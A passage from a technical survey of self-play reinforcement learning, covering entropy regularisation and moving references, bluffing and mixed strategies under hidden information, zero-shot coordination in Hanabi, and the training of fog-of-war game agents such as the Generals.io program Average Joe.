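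A defender of NFSP and PSRO could also object to the versions tested and how they were tuned. Rudolph and colleagues tested the original methods, from 2016 and 2017, although dozens of newer variants exist. Many of the starting settings for those methods came from examples written for much smaller problems, while PPO and its relatives started from an entropy bonus of 0.05, which earlier work on MMD had shown to be effective. The search varied most settings only between an eighth and eight times their starting value, so it could have missed a good combination further away.

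The researchers did widen one range. They raised the maximum number of games PSRO uses to train each new policy from 8,000 to 160,000, and the results got worse. In abrupt Hex, the exploitability of the best tenth of settings rose from 0.75 to 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. The defender's point about computing budget applies here, since at 160,000 games per policy, 10 million steps are enough for at most a dozen policies. All the methods were probably still improving when training stopped, and a pool method, which divides its budget among many policies, may need a longer run than a single learner.

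Longer runs might not be enough for methods based on fictitious play. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best responses, to rule out neural networks as the cause of its poor results. After 512 rounds, its exploitability was still 0.10, 0.19 and 0.29 in three of the games, where the best CFR variants had reached 0.001 or less.

Even among regularised methods, the ranking depends on the game. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) trained exploiters against policies for two larger games. In 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, the exploiters won at least 0.18 points a game against R-NaD and 0.37 against MMD, averaged over the seats. In 5×5 Battleship, the order reversed, with 0.58 against R-NaD and 0.51 against MMD. MMD's settings were the same for all games, so tuning them for each game might change either result.

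For a two-player zero-sum game of moderate size, the evidence favours starting with PPO and an entropy bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, because this takes little compute and is hard to outperform. A pool of opponents becomes more attractive when exploiters keep finding the same weakness, or when small random changes are unlikely to reach important strategies. The two approaches can be combined by training a regularised learner against old checkpoints.

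### A running average as the reference

A uniform reference pulls the policy towards every action equally, including terrible ones. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a player must walk across a small grid to select each move, and forfeits if they don't arrive in time. Most sequences of steps lead to a forfeit, so the policy keeps forfeiting while the uniform pull is strong. Once the pull is weak enough for the policy to reach the right squares, it is also too weak to make the policy mix its moves, and the policy ends up playing one move nearly every time.

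Their solution is to pull the learner towards a reference network whose weights are a moving average of the learner's recent weights. After each update, the reference weights move a small fraction of the way towards the current ones. As the learner stops forfeiting, the reference gradually does too, while the averaging preserves a mixture of the moves the learner has recently favoured. In this game the new method converged within 2 million steps, while a pull towards uniform play with steadily decreasing strength made no progress for about 7 million. On the ordinary game, without the walking, the methods performed equally well by the end.

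This result carried over only partly to the fighting game, where the same method won on average against both PPO versions, but the exploiters trained against it earned the highest returns. McDonald and colleagues also co-authored the work on the averaging method, which makes the unfavourable comparison more credible, though their light tuning limits what can be concluded from it.

Savcı studied a similar method, GARIP, and why a moving reference sometimes fails. A reference that lags too far behind pulls the learner back towards a policy it has outgrown. R-NaD keeps its reference fixed for $K$ updates, so the lag grows from zero to nearly $K$ before each reset, and the peak lag is about twice the average lag. A running average has a steady lag, so its peak lag equals its average lag. Savcı compared a running average with a reference reset every 200 updates in the Coin Game, where two players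 compete to collect coins on a grid. Both had an average lag of about 100 updates, but 10 of 40 runs with the resets collapsed into an easily exploited policy, compared with none of 40 with the running average.

The advantage depends on the settings. Resetting every 100 updates also prevented collapse, and a running average that moved half as fast collapsed in a quarter of its runs. Over all the settings Savcı tried, the failure rates were 25% for the running average and 32% for the resets, too close to show that either method is more reliable. The two methods performed equally well at their best settings, so GARIP's main benefit is that its usual setting is safe.

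### How to tell whether a game needs a pull

Savcı's tests on board games include one where the treatment made things worse. The table gives the win rate of a newly trained exploiter against each finished policy, averaged over eight runs, so lower is better:

| Game | Plain self-play | Fixed reference (MMD) | Reference reset at intervals (R-NaD) | Running average (GARIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
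| Othello | 94% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 87% | 52% | 43% |
| Hex, 11×11 | 93% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

Plain self-play was the hardest method to exploit in Animal Shogi, a small form of Japanese chess on a 3×4 board in which players can drop captured pieces back into play as their own. It also beat GARIP by 59% to 40% and R-NaD by 67% to 32% in direct matches of 2,048 games each, so the exploiter's failure was not just an artifact of that test.

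The fixed reference did badly in all four games, whereas a pull towards uniformly random play did well in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. This is probably partly because these board games have no hidden information, so perfect play needs no randomness and a constant pull towards random moves makes the agent play worse. Savcı also never weakened the pull during training.

A moving reference helped a lot in Connect Four and Othello, even though perfect play in those games needs no randomness. A learner far from perfect play can still cycle, with each version exploiting a new weakness in the last. Whether the rules hide anything is therefore only a rough guide to whether a pull towards a reference will help. In a game with simultaneous moves or private cards, it makes sense to expect cycling and include the pull from the start. In a game with perfect information, it is better to run a short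 test to see whether the pull helps.

Savcı's test looks at how exploitability changes during plain self-play. In Animal Shogi, an exploiter's win rate fell from 52% to 35% and then 28% as the learner went from 250 to 500 to 1,000 updates. It barely moved in Connect Four (from 90% to 82%) and Othello (from 97% to 93%), where the pull helped. A trainer can repeat this on any game:

1. Run plain self-play for a small part of the budget and save several checkpoints.
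2. Train new exploiters against each checkpoint, all with the same budget.
3. If their win rate falls steadily, leave the update alone.
4. If it stays level or rises, repeat the run with an entropy bonus or a running-average reference, and test it in the same way.

The fourth step is necessary because a flat curve can have causes other than cycling. In Hex the exploiter's win rate stayed at 93%, but no method helped, probably because a learner without search couldn't handle a board that large. A trainer who saw only the curve would have blamed plain self-play. The first step calls for several checkpoints because exploitability can dip partway through a cycle, as it did at the third update in the unregularised rock-paper-scissors example.

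Savcı reports that the shape of the curve matched the benefit of a moving reference in all six settings tested, but the curve fell steadily only in Animal Shogi. One game is weak evidence for skipping regularisation whenever the curve falls steadily. If the budget allows, a trainer can run versions with and without regularisation for a while, then compare them using exploiters and direct matches.

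## What hidden information changes in self-play

Self-play can go wrong without hidden information, as plain self-play did in Connect Four and Othello. But hidden information changes what good play looks like, what a position is worth, and what a player can conclude from an opponent's move. A poker game small enough to solve by hand shows all three changes.

### A bluffing game

Two players each put one chip in the pot. The first player receives a king or a jack with equal probability and keeps it hidden. The second player always holds a queen, and both players know this. The first player can check or bet one more chip. After a bet, the second player can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip. After a check or a call, they compare cards and the higher card takes the pot.

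With a king, betting never does worse than checking, so the first player always bets. Two probabilities remain: $b$, how often the first player bluffs by betting with a jack, and $c$, how often the second player calls a bet. A king wins one chip if the second player folds and two if they call, an average of $1+c$. A jack loses one chip by checking. A bluff wins one if the second player folds and loses two if they call, an average of $1-3c$. The first player's average result per hand is therefore

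$$J(b,c)=\tfrac12\big[(1+c)+b(1-3c)-(1-b)\big]=\tfrac12\,(2b+c-3bc)$$

At equilibrium, each player makes the other's two options equally good. With a jack, the first player does equally well by bluffing or checking when $1-3c=-1$, so the second player calls $c=2/3$ of bets. The second player does equally well by calling or folding when $c$ drops out of the formula for the first player's average winnings, which happens when the first player bluffs with $b=1/3$ of their jacks. The first player then wins an average of a third of a chip per hand.

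A learner that always picks its most probable move can't play a mixed strategy. Taking the more likely action at each decision in the equilibrium gives a player who never bluffs and always calls. When this player acts first, an opponent who folds to every bet holds its winnings to zero. When it acts second, an opponent who never bluffs wins half a chip a hand from it. Its exploitability is 0.25, compared with zero for the mixed strategy. Yu's Pokémon program had the same weakness when it always played its most probable move.

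Some learning methods have this problem by design. Rudolph and colleagues point out that some methods that learn the value of each action can't express a mixed strategy. Accurate values wouldn't help, because at equilibrium a player holding a jack loses one chip on average whether they bluff or check. The two values are equal, so they don't show that the player should bluff one time in three.

### What a hand is worth depends on the other hands

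The value of betting with a king depends on what the player would have done with a jack. If the first player never bluffs with the jack, a sensible opponent always folds, and betting the king wins one chip. If the first player always bluffs, the opponent always calls, and betting the king wins two. At equilibrium it wins 5/3 on average. Never bluffing and always bluffing both average zero over the two cards, so a player can't find the best policy by considering the king alone.

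In ordinary chess, the rules give each position a value under perfect play, whatever the players would have done in other positions. With hidden information, the best action in one state can depend on what the same player does in a completely different state, as Zhang and Sandholm (2026) note in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. The paper describes the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. In this game, a player's information set often contains as many as a million positions.

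Because of this dependence, the usual way of looking ahead fails, and planning with hidden information needs a different kind of search. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which wins and losses involving scissors count double. The equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Suppose the first player looks one move ahead and uses the equilibrium value of each resulting position, as a chess program would. All three values are zero, so the search can't recover the 40–40–20 split. If the player then chose evenly, an opponent who always played rock would gain an average of a third of a point per round.

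### Best replies that run in circles

In the bluffing game, the best reply to never bluffing is always folding, and the best reply to always folding is always bluffing. The best reply to always bluffing is always calling, and the best reply to always calling is never bluffing. In each of the four pairs of unmixed strategies, one player gains by switching.

Loops also occur among imperfect chess players, but working backwards from the end of a chess game gives a pair of deterministic policies that neither player can improve on by switching alone. The bluffing game has no such pair, so learners that keep switching to the best reply can never settle.

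Learners that make small adjustments also go in circles. Bluffing is profitable when the opponent calls less than two-thirds of the time, and calling is profitable when the opponent bluffs more than a third of the time. If both are rare at first, bluffing increases until calling becomes profitable. Calling then increases until bluffing becomes unprofitable. Bluffing then falls, followed by calling, and the cycle repeats. The strategies circle the equilibrium because neither player's incentive moves them towards it. An entropy bonus or another form of regularisation adds a pull towards the centre.

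### Reading the move of someone who isn't a copy

After a bet, the second player wants to know how likely the king is. The first player bets with every king and a fraction $b$ of the jacks, so the probability of a king is $1/(1+b)$. Calling is better than folding when this is below 75%:

| How often the opponent bluffs with a jack | Probability of a king after a bet | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | Fold |
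| One time in three | 75% | Either |
| Half the time | 67% | Call |
| Always | 50% | Call |

The rules determine only that kings and jacks are equally likely at the start. Everything the second player learns from the bet depends on the opponent's policy. In chess, the position is the same whoever made the moves that led to it.

Suppose a learner's copies bluff half the time. The learner finds that it should always call, which limits the copies to an average win of a quarter of a chip a hand, less than the third they would win at equilibrium. Against a new opponent who never bluffs, the learner loses half a chip a hand because it still assumes that a third of bets come from jacks, which was true only of its copies.

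A player who knows the opponent's policy can work out the correct odds for the opponent's cards, though not the cards themselves. Brown and colleagues use this idea to convert a game with private cards into a strategically identical one with no private information. In the original game, each player has one private card from a deck of 52. In the converted version, a referee holds the cards and the players can't see even their own. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with every possible card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the card the player actually has. Everyone can then update the odds on both players' cards. Each position in this version consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold.

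The equivalence requires every player to know every other player's policy. Self-play meets this condition automatically, since the same network plays both seats and could supply the announced probabilities. Real opponents don't announce their probabilities, so Brown and colleagues have to treat play against them as a separate problem.

In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy makes this ignorance harmless. If the second player calls two-thirds of the time, the formula gives the first player exactly a third of a chip for every value of $b$. In cooperative games the ignorance can still do harm, because two partners can each follow a good policy and misunderstand each other.

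### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. Players can see each other's cards but not their own. The team tries to build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hint tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. The maximum score is 25, and three misplayed cards end the game, usually with a score of zero.

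Copies trained together learn to attach extra meaning to hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card. The rules don't favour this code over thousands of others, so a separate training run will probably settle on a different one.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured how well separately trained agents cooperate in two-player Hanabi. They trained 12 agents with what was then the leading method, varying the random seed and the network's design. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves, but 2.52 when paired with agents from other runs. One agent used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another understood the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

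Their remedy, *Other-Play*, uses the fact that swapping the colours throughout a game of Hanabi changes nothing important. In every training game, each player sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so one player's blue may be the other's red. A code that depends on blue then fails, and the learner has to find one that works under any relabelling. When agents from separate training runs played together, their score rose from 2.52 to 15.32, while their score with copies of themselves barely changed, at 23.93. Training the network to predict which cards were playable raised the score between separate runs to 17.65 without Other-Play and to 22.07 with it.

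A game with ten levers is a simpler example of the principle. Two strangers each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play copies settle on one of the nine and score 1 with each other, but agents from two separate runs choose the same lever only about a ninth of the time. Other-Play treats the nine equal levers as interchangeable, so agents from every run choose the tenth and score 0.9 with agents from any other run.

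Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. The Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The test was small, but the gap is several times the standard errors of about 1.2 points. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 when paired with bots from other training runs that differed only in their random seed, so a good score between separate runs didn't guarantee a good score with people.

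### Later remedies, and what they leave out

Other-Play needs someone to list the game's symmetries, and it blocks only the codes that break them. In one run, agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes how other runs tended to use rank hints, and the partner often played the indicated card safely without knowing its colour. This tendency made Other-Play agents compatible with each other, but in later tests they averaged only 4.05 points with a partner that mainly used colour hints.

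*Off-Belief Learning*, by Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), changes how the learner interprets past moves. They point out that the value of what a player has seen so far depends on which policy produced the earlier moves, because that policy affects the odds on the hidden cards. Their learner assumes that a fixed reference policy made all the past moves and that its own policy will make all the future ones. The first reference policy acts at random. Its hints don't follow a plan, so a hint of green means only that the card is green, and no private code can form.

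This learner scored 20.92 with its own copy and 20.85 with learners from separate training runs, so a pair can score fairly well in Hanabi without inferring anything from each other's choices. The researchers then repeated the process, using the trained policy as the next reference each time. After four rounds, the learner scored 24.10 with its own copy and 23.76 with learners from separate runs. When paired with a bot that imitated human games, the fourth-round learner scored 16.76, compared with 8.55 for Other-Play.

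The entropy bonus that prevents cycling in competitive games also helps here. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained ordinary PPO with two strengths of the bonus. At 0.01, the top of the usual range of library defaults, two-player agents scored 24.51 with a copy of themselves and 15.45 with agents from other training runs. At 0.05, they scored 24.48 and 24.45. With four players, the stronger bonus raised the score between runs from 0.31 to 24.10. Forkel and colleagues also proved that with a strong enough bonus, an idealised form of this training reaches the same policy from any starting point.

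After training, each agent always chose its most probable action. That would be a bad strategy in the bluffing game, but partners in Hanabi have no reason to be unpredictable to each other. A player in a game with hidden information needs to randomize only when an opponent would profit from predicting its actions.

A strong bonus can also keep learners from finding a good solution. In one of their small examples, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. They earn 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light, which works only if both use the same code. She can also give up points to show Bob the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. When showing the pet takes 3 points, learners trained with a strong bonus find that solution and earn 7. When it takes 8, showing the pet would still earn 2, but Alice ends the game for 1 point because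 Bob's guesses during training are too random to make up for the 8 points.

When agents from separate runs of one method play together, their scores may also depend on the code they share. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using 11 variants of Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative game. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from others. This suggests shared code matters little, although one team built all 11 variants and tested only one method in one game.

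Compatibility with people is harder. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins for human players by training networks to imitate 101,096 two-player games from a Hanabi website. They then improved the networks by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human style. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested several methods with these stand-ins and with a hobbyists' program that follows written human conventions:

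| Method | Own copy | Separate run | Human stand-ins | Program using human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, weak entropy bonus | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO, strong entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, four rounds | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

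The agents in the second row coordinate almost perfectly with agents from separate runs, yet they do no better than the weakly regularised agents with human-like partners. Human conventions come from agreement among people rather than from the rules, so more self-play can't be expected to reveal them.

The agents in the last two rows have that missing information. A language model read a description of the conventions and wrote a program that plays by them. For the last row, a neural network then trained by self-play with a strong entropy bonus and a penalty for departing from the program's moves. The network kept the skill of self-play and used conventions its partners recognised. The partners in this test were still programs, and one of them was built to follow the same conventions the language model had read.

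### Does hidden information make self-play fail?

Much of the theory of two-player zero-sum games still holds when information is hidden. The bluffing game has an equilibrium and a definite value, and exploitability means the same thing as in chess. Copies of a policy average zero against each other, and a tester can train an exploiter against a frozen policy.

Hidden information alone is not enough to make self-play fail, because the learning rule matters as well as the rules of the game. All the games in Rudolph and colleagues' 7,000 runs hid information, and self-play with a suitable entropy bonus did well in them. Some games that hide information, such as the prisoner's dilemma, don't even require players to randomize. The main argument for blaming hidden information is that self-play can cycle, and Rudolph and colleagues accept that plain self-play can end with a policy that is as exploitable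 as possible.

In Hanabi, copies trained through self-play scored about 24 points out of 25 together but had trouble with other partners. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy from one equilibrium is still safe against a policy from another. Partners have no such guarantee, and neither do players in games with three or more sides, such as Big 2. For those games, low scores between agents from separate training runs are an easy warning to get, but high scores don't replace a test with the people or programs that the learner will actually meet.

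## Training under fog of war

Fog of war hides most of the map, the hidden part changes constantly, and a player can use moves to uncover some of it. Someone training a program for such a game has to decide what the network receives as input, how to keep track of earlier observations, and whether the critic receives the whole map during training.

One group trained two programs in very different ways for Generals.io, an online strategy game with several thousand regular players. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) describes zero v3, which reached the top 25 players. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes its successor, which played under two account names, one of them Average Joe, and became the highest-rated player on the site.

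### The rules of Generals.io

Two players share a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each starts with one base, called a *general*, and wins by capturing the other's. The generals lie at least 17 steps apart, among impassable mountains and 9 to 11 neutral castles, each holding 40 to 50 units. Both players move at once on each turn, which lasts half a second online. A move sends half the units on a cell, or all but one, to a neighbouring cell. Opposing units cancel one for one, and the larger force takes the cell. Generals and captured castles each produce one unit every other turn, and every cell a player owns gains one unit every 50 turns.

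Players see only their own cells and the eight cells around each of them. A public scoreboard also shows both players' total land and total army. If the opponent's army drops by about 45 without any fighting in view, they have probably taken a castle. If their army keeps growing while their land doesn't, they may be preparing an attack. The scoreboard doesn't show locations, so the player still has to work out where the attack will come from.

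### Remembering what the fog has covered

A network that received only the current view would lose track of an enemy army as soon as fog covered it. One solution is a *recurrent* network, which carries memory from turn to turn and learns what to store. Alternatively, the programmer can choose what to remember and add it to the input, as both Generals.io programs do. In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026), Straka explains that recurrent networks make each training update much slower, and that a few hand-picked facts were enough for very strong play.

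The memory of zero v3 stored the castles and generals it had found, the cells it had explored, the cells the opponent was known to have seen, and each side's last seven moves. Straka and Schmid identify a gap in this memory: it did not record when the program had uncovered a cell or how many units were there at the time. The later program's input fills much of that gap by including, for each cell, the last enemy army seen there and how long ago that was. The network also receives the opponent's land and army totals for the previous 512 turns, so it can follow trends on the scoreboard. Straka still expects that a learned memory would make the program stronger.

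### Suphx and the hidden tiles

A simulator has access to the whole state, so training can use facts that the finished player will never see. An early example is Suphx, a Microsoft program for Japanese mahjong (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020). Four players each hold up to 13 private tiles, and an information set contains more than $10^{48}$ states on average. Discarding a tile that an opponent needs can lose the round, so the quality of a discard depends heavily on tiles the player can't see.

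Li and colleagues first trained an "oracle" that saw every tile and became extremely strong. Training a normal player to imitate it worked badly. The oracle can safely discard a dangerous-looking tile when it sees that nobody needs it, but a normal player with the same hand cannot know that.

They therefore turned the oracle into a normal player. During further training, the program blanked out a random part of the hidden information, gradually raising the blanked share from none to all. Training then continued with a learning rate one-tenth as large, and the program discarded samples whose probability was far higher under the new policy than under the old one. Without these two measures, training was unstable and brought no further improvement.

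After 1.5 million training games each, the player trained with the oracle ranked higher than one trained without it in a test over a million games. The test compared only one trained player of each kind. Suphx itself later played 5,760 games on Tenhou, the most popular site for Japanese mahjong, and was rated above 99.99% of its ranked players.

Li and colleagues also suggested showing the hidden tiles only to the critic. This is now common, and it avoids having to take information away from the policy, because the finished player doesn't need a critic.

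A critic that sees the whole map makes training less noisy because its estimates change less when hidden units appear. Suppose a player in Generals.io marches into the fog and runs into a large army. A critic with the same fogged view lowers its estimate, so training penalizes the player's recent moves, even if they were reasonable. A critic that sees the whole map had already counted the army, so its estimate barely changes. Errors average out over enough games with either critic, but the one that sees the whole map needs fewer games. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) proved for a simple type of critic that seeing the state removes errors caused by situations that the player's memory can't tell apart.

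### What an all-seeing critic can get wrong

A critic that receives the true state but not what the agent has observed may estimate values as if the agent had information it lacks. Baisero and Amato (2021) tested this in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* on a task called Heaven-Hell. The agent stands at a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and can first visit a priest to learn which is which.

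Suppose heaven is worth 1 point and hell 0. An agent that has visited the priest scores 1, and an agent that guesses averages 0.5. The true state at the fork is the same in both cases. If half of the agent's arrivals there follow a visit, a critic that is given only the state learns a value of 0.75 for both, which is 0.25 too high for the uninformed agent. Its estimate is also the same when the agent leaves for the priest as when it returns, so the trip earns no credit.

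The effect of the critic's error on training depends on how the program calculates advantages. If the program uses only the final result of each game ($\lambda=1$ in the formula for plain self-play), it subtracts the same critic estimate whichever action the player takes, so the error cancels out on average. At lower values of $\lambda$, the critic's later estimates replace part of the result, and some of the error remains.

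Baisero and Amato's remedy is a critic that receives both the state $s$ and the player's history $h$, meaning everything the player has seen and done. In the example, it would give 1 after a visit and 0.5 without one. In general,

$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}_{s\mid h}\big[V(h,s)\big]$$

so averaging this critic's values over the states that are possible given the history gives exactly what the policy can expect. The policy therefore isn't rewarded for acting on hidden facts. A lucky guess at the fork gets an advantage of +0.5 and an unlucky one −0.5, and these cancel because the agent can't tell the two cases apart.

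Baisero and Amato ran each type of critic 20 times on eight navigation tasks. The critic that received only the state matched the best method on one task. On the other seven, training with it failed, led to poor play, or collapsed partway through. The critic with both inputs did as well as or better than the others on all eight tasks, and was the only one to solve the two versions of Heaven-Hell.

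The error is small when little is hidden. In Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), a simulated drone with a camera chased another drone. A critic given only the state did as well as the alternatives in an open arena, and fell slightly behind only when a wall could hide the target. The best critic took the state and a copy of the policy's memory as input. Louette and colleagues proved that this is as good as using the full history, because the policy's future moves depend on the past only through its memory.

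The evaders followed fixed scripts, and the proof doesn't directly cover an opponent with a learned memory. By the same reasoning, a critic in self-play should receive both players' memories, since both affect what happens next.

Giving the critic extra information can also encourage overfitting. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gave a critic the reference answers while a language model trained on mathematics problems. Training rewards rose faster, but the score on a separate test peaked earlier and then declined. The risk is probably smaller in a game whose simulator can generate unlimited new maps.

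### Noise from moves that players choose at random

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) shows that advantage estimates can be noisy even with a perfect critic that sees everything. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), described in the account of plain self-play, adds up the critic's prediction errors after a move.

Matching pennies, played for one point, shows the problem. The first player, who wins if the coins match, chooses heads. The second player can't see that coin and chooses heads or tails with equal probability, so heads is worth exactly 0 on average, and a perfect critic estimates it at 0. When the second player chooses, the critic's estimate jumps to +1 or −1, and GAE attributes most of that jump to the first player's choice. If $\lambda$ is 0.95, heads gets an advantage of +0.95 or −0.95 instead of 0.

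This noise fades in chess as the policy becomes more certain of its best move, but it persists in games with hidden information because good players keep randomising. Heads and tails are equally good choices for the second player, but a critic that sees both coins values one as a win and the other as a loss.

Fan and Farina's remedy, *Q-boosting*, uses a critic that estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in every state. The value of a state is then the average over the policy's own probabilities, $V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(s,a)$, and the advantage is

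$$\hat A_t=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)+\sum_{k\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\big[r_{t+k}+\gamma V(s_{t+k+1})-Q(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\big]$$

The terms in square brackets now compare what happened with the value of the action the player chose. In matching pennies, the critic already assigns +1 to a second coin showing heads, so the bracket is zero, and the first player's choice gets its correct advantage of 0. A real critic makes mistakes, so the method replaces noise from sampled moves with errors from the critic. Fan and Farina proved that this helps whenever those errors are small enough.

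They tested it in Liar's Dice and the abrupt versions of hidden Hex and tic-tac-toe, three games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Exploitability was more than 15% lower than with the best of four tuned alternatives, for about 5% more computation. One of the alternatives was PPO with a critic that sees the full game state, so the critic's extra information alone can't explain the gain.

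The method also beat PerfectDou, previously the strongest program for the three-player card game Dou Dizhu, by 0.152 points a game over 100,000 deals. In two-player no-limit poker, it won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the program Slumbot, a result Fan and Farina don't consider decisive.

Q-boosting needs a value for every available action, so it suits games with short lists of moves. Fan and Farina had to split each Dou Dizhu decision into steps to cut the longest list from 27,472 options to 35.

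### Training on wins and losses alone

Average Joe reached the top without an all-seeing critic or Q-boosting. Its critic is a second output of the policy network, so it reads the same fogged input. No experiment on the program tested an all-seeing critic, so nobody knows whether one would have helped. Straka compared settings of $\lambda$ for GAE. In two long runs, 0.7 led for the first 70 hours, and then 0.9 overtook it. That fits the view that sampling noise does the most harm when data are scarce, although two runs are weak evidence.

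The network started from random weights, played only against its current copy, and trained on both players' moves. The only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and games that reached 2,048 turns counted as draws. Straka also avoided *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less. Discounting gives a losing learner a reason to stall and delay the penalty when it should take risks to try to win.

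An untrained agent playing at random almost never captures a general 17 steps away, so at first there would be hardly any wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore used a *curriculum* that started with the two generals only 2–6 steps apart. Each time the agent won at least 60% of 512 games against a random player, the distance increased, first to 4–8 steps, then 6–13, 11–17 and finally the full 17–28.

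An entropy bonus kept the policy from settling too early on a narrow style. The bonus's weight started at 0.05 and fell to about 0.006 by the end, well below the 0.05 to 0.2 that worked best in Rudolph and colleagues' small games. Three runs with different schedules for the bonus and the learning rate reached similar playing strength.

The program also skipped most of its data. Many moves teach the network little because they come from games that one side has already won. Each update used only the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative, and took about 9 seconds instead of 20. Over 24 hours, runs that skipped some of the data ended 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of runs that used all of it.

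The final run took seven days on four H200 GPUs and covered about 40 billion turns. This was possible because the simulator runs on the GPU and can play over 40 million turns a second with random moves. The simulator used for zero v3 played a few thousand turns a second.

### Results against people and programs

Straka and colleagues entered one fixed version of the program on the public one-on-one ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period. It ran on a laptop without a graphics processor and needed about 32 milliseconds per move.

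| Opponents | Won | Lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa, a top human | 189 | 67 | 74% |
| shimatetsu, a top human | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| Humans rated 100 or more | 110 | 48 | 70% |
| All humans | 877 | 192 | 82% |
| Human.exe, a hand-written program | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| zero v3 | 22 | 1 | 96% |

Mithraaaa and shimatetsu share the highest rating any human reached in those two months, and their rows include a few later games. The 32–18 record against Mithraaaa is strong evidence of who was stronger, because an even match would produce a score that good only about 3% of the time. The one loss to zero v3 came from a connection failure.

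Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's ratings in six ways from 173,776 ranked games, and the program came first each time. Among players with at least 100 games, the estimated chance that someone else deserved an equal or higher rating was below 5% in five of the calculations and 11% in the sixth, which reflects only about the last ten games of each player.

### What changed since the 2025 program

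| | zero v3 (2025) | Average Joe (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Imitation of 16,320 human games | Random weights |
| Reward | Result plus a bonus for material | Result only |
| Opponents | Three recent past versions | Current copy |
| Training on graphics processors | 36 hours on one | Seven days on four |
| Best result | Top 25 | First |

Imitating strong players had taken zero v3 to about the top 150. Plain self-play then made it extremely aggressive, which good defenders could exploit. Straka and Schmid corrected this with *reward shaping*, an extra reward for improving the position. Each position gets a score $\phi$ based on the ratio of the two players' land, army and castles, and each move earns the change in that score:

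$$r_{\text{shaped}}=r+\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

Over a whole game, the gains and losses of $\phi$ cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting position, so the best policy stays the same. But the learner finds out much sooner which moves help. The program with shaping won 71.9% of its games against the one without it.

Straka and Schmid then trained the program against a pool of three past versions. The new version won 70.2% of 2,000 games against its predecessor, but both versions won 73.6% of their games against the program that had only imitated humans. Some of the new version's gain over its predecessor may have come from extra training rather than from the pool.

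The 2026 program reached the top of this ladder without a pool, so a pool isn't necessary to get there. A pool might still have helped, but we can't tell from this result, because the two programs differ in many other ways and none of the 2026 experiments included one.

### Averaged weights and reward shaping

Average Joe plays with a running average of its weights rather than the latest weights from training. Each update keeps 99.9% of the old average and adds 0.1% of the new weights, so the average mostly reflects the last thousand updates. Straka and colleagues compared the two in three full-size runs, with 500 games between them at every thousandth update. The average was weaker for the first few thousand updates because it still contained much of the weights from early in training. From update 4,000 on, it was ahead at every checkpoint of every run, by a mean of 65 Elo points, or a score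 of about 59%. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 32 points, or about 55%.

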